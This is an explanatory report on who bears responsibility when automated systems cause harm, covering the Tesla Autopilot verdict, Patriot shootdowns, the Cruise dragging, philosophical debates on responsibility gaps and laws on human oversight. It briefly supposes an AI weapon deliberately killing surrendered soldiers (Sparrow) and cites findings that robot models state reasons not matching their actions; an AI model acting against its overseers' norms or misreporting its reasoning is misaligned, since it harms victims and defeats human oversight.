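Benavides's family and Angulo based their case on decisions that Tesla had made long before the crash. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot was for limited-access roads, such as motorways, but the software let drivers use it on a road with junctions and stop signs. The plaintiffs also argued that the car did too little to check whether drivers were paying attention, and that Tesla's publicity encouraged them to trust it too much. They used data recovered from the car's computer to argue that it had detected the obstacle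 ahead.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It put the harm at $129 million and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The jury assigned McGee 67 per cent of the fault, twice Tesla's share, but that did not determine what he paid, because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant at the trial. The verdict left Tesla owing $243 million. More than four-fifths of that was punitive damages, which depend on how a company behaved rather than on its share of the fault for a crash, and are meant to deter it from doing the same again.

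In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

### Supervising an automatic weapon: Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that tracks objects in the air, classifies them, and either recommends launching an interceptor or launches one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard them.

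The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated the aircraft electronically but got no reply because the Tornado's identification equipment was not working. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

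The British board of inquiry traced most of the causes to decisions made before that minute. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile covered many types used around the world, rather than the threat Iraq posed, so a descending aircraft could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of which aircraft were flying where. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

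The crew formally had the strongest form of control in any of these cases, since nothing would have happened without their decision. But almost everything they knew about the target came from the machine whose output they were supposed to check.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The officer apparently meant to prepare for a decision about whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

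A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot had worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more control. The system hit all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged, but it also hit two friendly targets. The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. With that many encounters, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody.

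Neither shooting led to a publicly reported prosecution of a crew member. The published inquiries mostly criticised the classification software, the training and the missing communications.

### Nobody in the immediate loop: San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran over her at about 19 mph, then stopped.

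The car then started moving again. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, examined the car's data. They found that the car had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. After a minor side impact, the sensible response is to get out of traffic, so the software began to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph before it detected that its wheels were turning abnormally and made its final stop.

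Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known something serious had happened and would not have driven on.

No person approved the pullover or had a chance to veto it, and remote staff connected only after the car had stopped. Engineers shaped that decision when they made pulling over the standard response to a collision. The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is usually a good idea, but here it caused further injuries.

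People did control what happened next. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the following morning. When they met regulators, they played the video but did not mention the dragging. The investigators found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both safety and misrepresentation. The company recalled 950 cars in November, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior staff in December. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

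- $112,500 to California's utilities regulator
- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- $500,000 in a deal with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admitted to submitting a false report

All three penalties concerned what Cruise had told the authorities or left out. They totaled a little over $2.1 million, far less than the $8 million to $12 million that the company reportedly paid the injured woman. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

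### Did blame follow control?

Control can mean what a person could do at the time, or what somebody had arranged in advance, and the two seldom belonged to the same people:

| Case | What the nearest person could do | Who had set the conditions | Main consequences so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | Answer one question | Waymo | School-bus tickets for Waymo and two open federal inquiries |
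| Tempe | Watch, steer and brake throughout | Uber | Probation for the operator; a settlement but no charge for Uber |
| Key Largo | Steer and brake throughout | Tesla | $243 million against Tesla; a separate settlement by the driver |
| Iraq (the Tornado) | Hold fire, with about a minute to decide | The US Army and the Patriot's designers | Criticism of the system and training; no reported prosecution |
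| San Francisco | Nothing during the dragging | Cruise | Lost permits, penalties and dismissals at Cruise |

The pattern of responsibility is fairly sensible when judged by how much control people had at the time. Vasquez and McGee could have prevented their crashes by watching the road, and the NTSB and the Miami jury each treated the driver as the main cause. The Patriot crew had much less chance of making the right decision, and the inquiry judged them less harshly.

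Responsibility was much less predictable for those who exercised control in advance. Uber and Tesla both relied on a person to watch a system that made watching difficult. Uber avoided charges and Tesla faced a very large verdict, partly because the cases went through different procedures. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentages and an accident inquiry can list as many causes as it finds. Because Uber settled, no jury divided the fault for Herzberg's death.

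The Cruise case shows that blame can depend on who controlled something other than the robot, in this case the company's reports. Cruise might have faced serious trouble over the dragging alone, but it was fined because the reports were incomplete, and the people who wrote them had time to think.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure despite having had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators'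 mistakes, although confusing instruments or automation had helped to cause them.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is. The idea is best treated as a hypothesis. A case fits it only if the nearest person had limited control and took more of the blame than that control justified, while the organisation behind the machine escaped some of its share.

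The Tempe case fits the hypothesis best. The operator was the only person convicted, and Uber, which had removed her colleague and programmed the pause, was not charged. Her level of control fits less well, since she had a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds to use them. But decades of research had shown that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, so she had less control in practice than in theory. The NTSB also criticised Uber at length in its report, which doesn't fit the hypothesis so well.

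The Key Largo crash doesn't fit the pattern, because McGee had real control and misused it, and Tesla did not escape responsibility. Tesla's defence did follow the pattern by blaming the crash entirely on the driver, but the jury rejected it. The Patriot shootings meet the first condition but not the others, because the inquiries looked beyond the crews to the software and training. Cruise had no operator who could take the blame, so the blame fell on the company.

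Only one of the four cases clearly fits the crumple zone idea, which is weak support for it. But these cases are unusual because they all led to long investigations or a trial, which tend to uncover a company's part in an accident. When a warehouse robot breaks somebody's wrist, a supervisor may write "operator error" on a form without anyone checking the software. If the crumple zone is common, it is probably most common in accidents like that.

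Experiments give the idea some further support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge fictional crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, as happened in Tempe, people blamed the human more than the machine.

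The Austin case will be a useful test, because the agent had even less control than Vasquez. The agent could not see the street directly, steer or brake, and the question was one of many they answered in a shift. If the NTSB's final report names the agent's wrong answer as the probable cause and treats the car's reliance on it as background, the agent will have become a crumple zone. If the NTSB instead examines why one mistaken word was enough to move a car that had already stopped correctly, more of the responsibility will fall on the people who designed the exchange.

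## Does a robot's decision leave nobody responsible?

In most of the accidents above, investigators could identify somebody who had made a poor choice, such as looking away from the road or removing a second operator. Some philosophers argue that robots will also cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

In an invented case of the kind they have in mind, a warehouse buys carts that run on a learned policy. Everyone in the training recordings wore an orange vest, so the policy learned to brake for orange vests rather than for people. Nobody knows this, because the carts passed all their tests. A visiting electrician without a vest kneels in an aisle to reach a socket, and a cart runs into her and breaks her ankle.

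The question of who is responsible can mean several things:

- Causal responsibility concerns what brought the accident about. The cart did, and so did the training recordings. A falling branch can be responsible in this sense.
- Moral responsibility means that other people can fairly blame someone for the accident.
- Legal responsibility means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. It does not always require blame, since some laws make a company pay for harm that it took care to avoid.
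- Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and answer for it. The warehouse manager owes the electrician an explanation even if the manager did nothing wrong.

Authors use these words differently. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) uses "accountability" to mean deserving blame or praise. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean being answerable, as this report does, and lists those who may demand answers, including courts, professional bodies, auditors and the public. The gap argument is mainly about blame, so even if it succeeds, somebody may still have to explain the accident or pay for it.

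### Machines that learn

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual way of assigning responsibility. The full argument, with a step that other philosophers spelled out later, runs as follows:

1. People can fairly blame someone for a harm only if that person had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines learn, and nobody can control or foresee everything they do as a result.
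3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine itself.
4. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias illustrates the first step with a candle. If somebody uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down, that is their fault. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Similarly, an operator learns from a machine's manual how the machine will behave, and by relying on the manual takes over both control and responsibility.

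No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias describes how programmers gradually lost control of their products. They once wrote every line of a program and could find and fix any error. Developers cannot find errors in a neural network by reading it line by line, so they can only test it and observe how it responds. If the machine keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date.

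In one of his examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

The second step is open to doubt. The maker of the robot dog could not have predicted the gallop, but it could have limited the dog's speed. Matthias also concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He replies that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle the same tasks. That may be true of exploring Mars, but a warehouse can often use a cart that brakes for any object less than 3 m away. If the warehouse buys the learned version to save time, somebody has made a choice they can be asked to justify.

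The carts in the example also stopped learning before delivery. Their developer couldn't read the policy but could have kept testing it for as long as necessary, for instance with people in different clothes. Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that change after they leave the factory.

### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The AI has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime.

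Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine, and rejects all three. The programmers may have warned the military about the system's limits, and they could not predict what it would learn. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander is responsible for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place, but the robot, unlike a shell, chooses its target. Sparrow also argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that people could take seriously.

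Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame. He thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, out of respect for the enemy. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

He thinks requiring a person to approve every strike would help only for a while. Fighting is getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and a country that removes the person gains an advantage. A pilot who has the final say may also depend on a computer to identify the target, as the Patriot crews did in Iraq.

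Sparrow's argument concerns machines that choose their own ends, and he doesn't claim that any existing weapon does so. He compares the weapons of 2007 to artillery, for which the commander remains responsible. He also says that unpredictability alone doesn't make a machine autonomous. By that standard, his argument doesn't apply to the cart in aisle 7, which hit the electrician because it failed to detect her, not because it chose to. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he judged the philosophical case against such weapons to be weaker than some critics had maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban.

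Matthias's version applies to far more robots, but only if being unable to predict and control a robot is enough to excuse everyone, and most critics deny that it is.

### Robots as collaborators

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that people don't normally escape blame by using something unpredictable. Somebody who switches on a dangerous machine that acts on random numbers is responsible for the damage it does, because they knew they could not control it.

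Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car is an agent of a sort, since it pursues goals and follows rules. But people give it those goals, supervise it and can stop or change it. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and directs it, so the adult is responsible. Courts have long had doctrines for dealing with people who get others to do wrong for them. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay from the technology ethics institute IEET, recommends applying those doctrines to robots.

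Nyholm's question is therefore which person is responsible. He suggests asking who supervises the robot, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works. For the cart, the answers include different people. The manager can switch it off, the developer understands it best, and a supervisor at a screen is best placed to watch it. Nyholm admits that he doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between them and allows that a real gap could arise if people lost control of a robot altogether.

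Blame is also easier to assign in the bank robbery than in most accidents, because the adult wanted the bank robbed, while nobody wanted the electrician hurt. Being in charge of a project does not make someone blameworthy for everything that goes wrong in it. Nyholm's model also depends on effective supervision. He thinks it makes sense to hold the person in a partly automated car responsible because they would take over if necessary, but people who watch a reliable machine for hours often fail to step in when needed.

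### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that blame requires control and asks what exactly a commander controls. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they could give such that:

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

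The warehouse manager controls whether people in the aisles face a risk from the carts, because that risk exists exactly when the carts go out. The manager controls this risk without controlling whether a cart hits this electrician, since on most evenings the carts go out and nobody gets hurt.

Suppose there are 40 carts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring somebody during a shift. Over 250 shifts, the expected number of injuries is:

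40 × 250 / 10,000 = 1

The manager cannot know who will be hurt or when, but can expect about one injury a year. Matthias argues that such statistics don't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee how any one machine will behave. Himmelreich replies, more convincingly, that we routinely hold people responsible for taking risks, and that nobody would excuse a killer who let a machine pick one of two victims at random.

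But knowingly taking a risk is not always wrong. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision and perhaps apologise, but may not deserve blame. The same could be true of a careful warehouse manager. Himmelreich shows that somebody is answerable for the risk, but he leaves open whether anyone is to blame for the injury.

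The commander also controls less than the definition suggests. Himmelreich describes the outcome under the commander's control as the weapon going out and bombing either some target or none, which is hard to distinguish from the weapon simply going out.

Thomas Simpson and Müller also answer Sparrow by looking at risk. They ask how much failure people should tolerate from a killer robot, and argue that some malfunctions could be permissible. On their approach, regulators must set an acceptable failure rate and the people who build and use the robot must keep to it, though this is little comfort to anyone injured when the robot fails.

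### What if everyone was careful?

Königs asks when a responsibility gap would arise. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. It injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted. She is still to blame because she was negligent, and she would be more to blame if she had known of a high risk or wanted to cause harm. So a gap can arise only when everyone took proper care, and Königs says that people who believe in gaps have not explained which cases those are.

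This seems right, and it may resolve the orange-vest case. If a competent developer would have tested the cart with people in ordinary clothes, this developer was negligent and there is no gap in responsibility. A gap exists only if no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed the fault.

Königs also denies that such gaps would do much harm. He argues that they would not encourage carelessness, since careless people would still be to blame. As for respect, he thinks avoiding civilian deaths matters far more than being able to name somebody responsible for them. If a robot weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, that would be a reason to use it.

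His answer on incentives depends on people agreeing about what proper care is and being able to prove that somebody failed to take it. With a new kind of machine, they may not agree about how much testing is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it is also harder to reconstruct what went wrong in a complicated system. A negligent developer could deserve blame and still avoid it because nobody can show why the cart failed to brake. That would not strictly be a responsibility gap, though it would look like one to the electrician.

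Other philosophers reject the gap more completely. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. He is right that people already respond to wrongdoing by demanding reasons and correcting behaviour as well as by blaming, but retraining a cart is a poor substitute for an apology from somebody who could have acted differently.

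Kiener (2025) argues that the problem is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes. The cart accident fits this account well, since the developer, the manager and whoever let a visitor in without a vest all contributed. But if a dozen people each have a small share of the responsibility, each may feel that the accident was somebody else's fault.

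*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into two, one about knowledge and the other about control. The split is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Better testing might have revealed that the cart responded to vests, while a supervisor who knows about the fault but cannot stop the cart needs a brake.

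Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older one about the role that feelings such as resentment should play in responsibility, which new facts about robots won't settle. When a careful developer's robot causes an accident, there is a gap if responsibility is essentially about whom we can fairly resent, but there may be none if it is also about who should explain the accident and put things right.

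### Paying without blaming

The electrician needs money for her medical bills whether or not anybody deserves blame. Matthias himself notes that society uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose proposal Nyholm summarises, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose two people own identical cars and use them with equal care, and one of the cars hits a pedestrian. The owners took the same risk and differ only in luck, so it seems unfair to make one of them pay everything. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that all users share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax.

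This is probably the most practical reply, because the victim gets paid without having to prove what happened inside a neural network. But if every cart owner pays the same premium, a developer who tests carefully gets no reward for it. Insurers could charge more for carts with worse records, but they need enough accidents to work out which those are.

Payment may also leave people dissatisfied. The philosopher John Danaher warns of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody after a robot causes harm but cannot find anyone who deserves it. He fears that they will punish the wrong person or lose trust in the law. Königs doesn't think that institutions should cater to this desire for retribution. Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some gaps are welcome. When every option is terrible, leaving the choice to a machine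 may spare a person from bearing responsibility for it. This might make sense for a doctor who has one ventilator and two patients, but the principle is dangerous if a company can use it to avoid explaining its choices.

A person or company could also accept responsibility, and *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether they can do this just by saying so. Nyholm describes how companies have already taken different positions. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google said that it bore some responsibility. After a fatal crash that May, Tesla said that its customer was always in control and responsible. If taking responsibility is voluntary, the companies with the most to lose have the most reason to refuse. Matthias seems to have reached a similar view, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google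 and Apple.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Danaher's worry is partly a prediction about how people react. In 2006, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds tested such reactions by having people work with a robot and varying how autonomous it was. When the robot was more autonomous, participants blamed it more and blamed themselves and the other people less. When the robot explained what it was doing, they blamed the other people less but blamed the robot as much as before.

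People also apply different standards to robots than to humans. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, about a choice between sacrificing one person and letting several die. Participants expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and blamed a robot more than a human for not making it.

A 2021 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked people about decisions on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person who did the same job, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave the person more of the forward-looking kinds of responsibility, such as a duty to make sure things go well.

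People are therefore quite willing to blame machines, although most philosophers think this makes little sense. Blaming a robot could mean that the people behind it get too little blame, as Richards and Smart feared when they described the Android Fallacy. This is compatible with Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame a human driver more than the car when both make mistakes, because a person may get more blame than the machine and still get less than they would have with a less autonomous one.

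Participants in such studies judge who is to blame in short stories or simple tasks, and know that nobody will lose a job or go to prison. The results are better evidence of people's first reactions than of what a court or an employer would do. They also can't show who deserves blame, since people may blame the wrong party.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should keep such control but did not define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition that also covers other robots, such as self-driving cars.

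In a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Somebody who knows they should run into the street to help, but can't because of a severe phobia, fails the first test. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both tests to the whole system of people and machines.

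Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. It borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to follow the truth even if things had been different. For a person in the cart's path, this means:

- if there were a person there, the system would register one and stop
- if there were nobody there, the system would not register a person

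Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, until researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The cart has the same fault. It was tracking vests instead of people, and it stopped for everyone in the tests only because they all wore one.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They don't have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we trace the crash to the decision to drink before driving.

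The two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so nobody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a real responsibility gap.

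On their account, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control, because they don't know whether the signal is correct. A designer hundreds of miles away may have such control. Changing a robot's surroundings can also improve control, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they can't cope with cyclists.

Meaningful control doesn't make a system good, however. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the blame is easy to trace. Whoever applies the conditions must also decide whose reasons count when the warehouse operator wants speed and the electrician wants safety, and how often a cart may fail to detect a person and still count as tracking people.

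### One cart, three places for the supervisor

Suppose the warehouse, worried about its carts, gives a remote supervisor a part in every trip. It could give her any of these jobs:

| Job | What she sees | What she can change | What the log shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing: say whether a picture contains a person | One dim picture of aisle 7 | What the cart takes to be in the aisle | Her answer |
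| Deciding: approve the cart's route | A line on a map | Whether the cart enters the aisle | Her approval |
| Stopping: press a button if something looks wrong | Live video | Whether the cart brakes | When she pressed the button |

In the sensing job, she mistakes the kneeling electrician for a toolbox and answers "No". The system fails to track whether a person is there, because it depends on one person's reading of a poor picture. Whether the accident traces to her depends on what the warehouse told her. If she knew the cart would drive on her answer alone, the accident traces to her, because she should have said she couldn't tell. If she thought the cart would check for itself, it doesn't, because she didn't understand the system.

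In the deciding job, she approves 300 routes an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and nearly all of them are fine. She would approve this route whether or not the electrician was there, so her approval does not improve tracking. She knows she will get the blame if something goes wrong, but she doesn't know that the cart looks for vests. The developer could find that out more easily but assumes that her approval covers the risk. The warehouse has put a human in the loop and created the kind of gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

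In the stopping job, she sees the electrician when the cart is 3 m away. The cart is moving at 2 m/s and needs 2 m to stop, so she has half a second to press the button. If she takes 1.5 seconds, the cart reaches the electrician without slowing down. She has the knowledge she lacked in the other jobs, but too late to control what the cart does.

She may still have had a duty before the shift began. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. If she knew she would have only half a second and told nobody, she bears some responsibility. If her employer never let her practise, the employer bears more of it.

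The carts could instead run without a supervisor, after an engineer has approved them for release. She tests them with people standing, kneeling and lying down, in all sorts of clothes, and finds the problem with the vests. She adds a scanner that makes the cart brake for any object in its path, and has the warehouse close an aisle to carts while visitors are working there. She signs the release knowing she will have to answer for it. She has never seen aisle 7, but this system comes much closer to tracking people, and its behaviour can be traced to somebody who understands it. If a cart still hits someone because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have found, she will owe an explanation but may deserve no blame.

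Moving the supervisor therefore changes what she knows, what she can do about it and what the log records as her choice, all of which affect how much blame she deserves. It doesn't change the electrician's injury or need for compensation, and the developer and the manager are still responsible for what they did earlier. A warehouse can't pass on its own responsibility by adding a person at the end of the process.

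Methnani and colleagues argue that investigators need records of the decisions of everyone involved, as well as those of the machine. In the deciding job, the log would contain the supervisor's name next to the word "approved". To judge her fairly, an investigator would also need to know who decided to give her 12 seconds for each route.

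## What do laws require of the person, the company and the record?

By the time a court or an accident inquiry divides up the blame, somebody has already settled who supervised the robot, what they could see and what the log would contain. Laws can fix these things in advance. Several of the most important ones had not yet taken effect in December 2026:

| Rule | Part of the loop | Who answers | In force in December 2026? |
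| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | All three stages | Developer, and the organisation that uses the system | No. It starts in December 2027 or August 2028, and reaches most robots only indirectly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly the act stage, and what a remote supervisor can see | Manufacturer | No. It applies from 20 January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | All three stages while the car drives itself | Authorised company or licensed operator | Mostly not. The government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |
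| German Road Traffic Act | Decide stage (approving manoeuvres) and act stage (switching off) | The vehicle's keeper, its technical supervisor and its manufacturer | Yes, since 2021 |
| Senator Markey's planned US bill | Remote help with sensing and deciding | Companies | No. It is a proposal |
| California's driverless permits | Limits set beforehand | Permit holder | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Mainly the decide stage | Commanders, operators and senior officials | Yes, as Pentagon policy |
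| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Sense and decide stages | States, if they agree | No. Drafting runs from 2027 to 2028 |

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The people who do this must be able to:

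- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware that people tend to rely on machines too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The developer is therefore responsible for making oversight possible, and the organisation using the system is responsible for ensuring it takes place. Article 14 puts no duty on the overseer personally.

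Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risks and the system's autonomy, but it gives no figures. A warehouse that gives its supervisor 12 seconds to approve each cart's route could claim to comply, since she can reject any route. An inspector could reply that nobody can interpret a route properly in that time. The technical standards meant to settle such questions are late.

The EU postponed these rules partly because the standards were delayed. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A developer that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model under the old rules as long as the design doesn't change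 significantly.

### How the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together

Most robots are machines in EU law, and the Omnibus changed their position completely. The AI Act has two lists of product laws. For products on the first list, the Act's high-risk rules apply alongside the product's own law. For products on the second, almost none of them apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from the first list to the second, so Article 14 will not apply directly to a warehouse cart or a factory arm just because it is a machine with AI in it. (Cars were on the second list from the start.)

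The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on oversight and logs. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, says in its guide *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer should not then need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

That saves paperwork, but the duty in Article 26 of the AI Act to choose a competent person to oversee the cart and give her enough authority may be lost. The Omnibus lists the parts of the Act that the Commission has to carry over, and the list includes neither Article 26 nor an equivalent duty. The manufacturer will have to make a cart that somebody can oversee. Older workplace laws still require employers to train workers to use equipment safely, but they don't cover automation bias or approval quotas.

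Article 14 applies from December 2027 to AI that monitors and evaluates workers, because that is one of the individually listed uses. If the warehouse uses AI to score how fast its supervisor approves routes, that AI may need human oversight eight months before the carts do.

A machine's design also affects whether its AI counts as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or the machine itself, and the machine must need approval from an outside body. The Omnibus excludes AI that only helps with matters such as convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned policy that decides when the cart brakes for people clearly endangers them if it fails. But if the manufacturer adds an independent scanner that stops the cart for any object, it could argue that the policy only chooses efficient routes and that its failure would endanger nobody. This gives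 manufacturers a reason to add a simple backup, which is welcome as long as somebody checks that the backup works.

### What a machine's maker has to build

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive. Its own rules for autonomous machines will apply about 18 months before the Commission's additions must apply. Machines whose behaviour develops through machine learning must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. These rules limit the act stage regardless of the decide stage's output.

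The regulation allows a remote supervisor to start or stop a mobile machine, or bring it to a safe position, only when she can see the area where it moves and works, either directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must give her a complete and accurate view of its operation and warn her of present or approaching danger. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not run.

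These requirements would rule out some jobs a warehouse might give its supervisor. A line on a map doesn't show her the aisle, so she probably could not lawfully start a cart based on it. One dim picture of a kneeling electrician is hardly a complete and accurate view either. Live video might qualify. The regulation sets no minimum time for pressing the button, but half a second is too short however good the picture is.

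Where relevant, a self-learning machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. This will be difficult for manufacturers of robots that run on vision-language-action models. Foutter and colleagues found that the reasons such a model writes often don't match its movements. A robot that gives a clear but false reason would satisfy a careless reading of this rule but make its operator less safe.

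### Britain: a company in place of the driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car drives itself only if no individual is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't call a car self-driving in Britain if it relies on a person to watch for the car's mistakes. Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed this test, because Vasquez's job was to watch the road.

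A company that wants approval for such a car must become the car's "authorised self-driving entity" and be responsible for how it drives. The Act calls a person at the controls the user-in-charge. They have immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but can lose it if they don't take over after the car gives them proper notice. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems.

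The government can fine these companies, order them to make changes, or suspend their authorisation. It must also write safety principles that hold the cars to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average for all drivers, which includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

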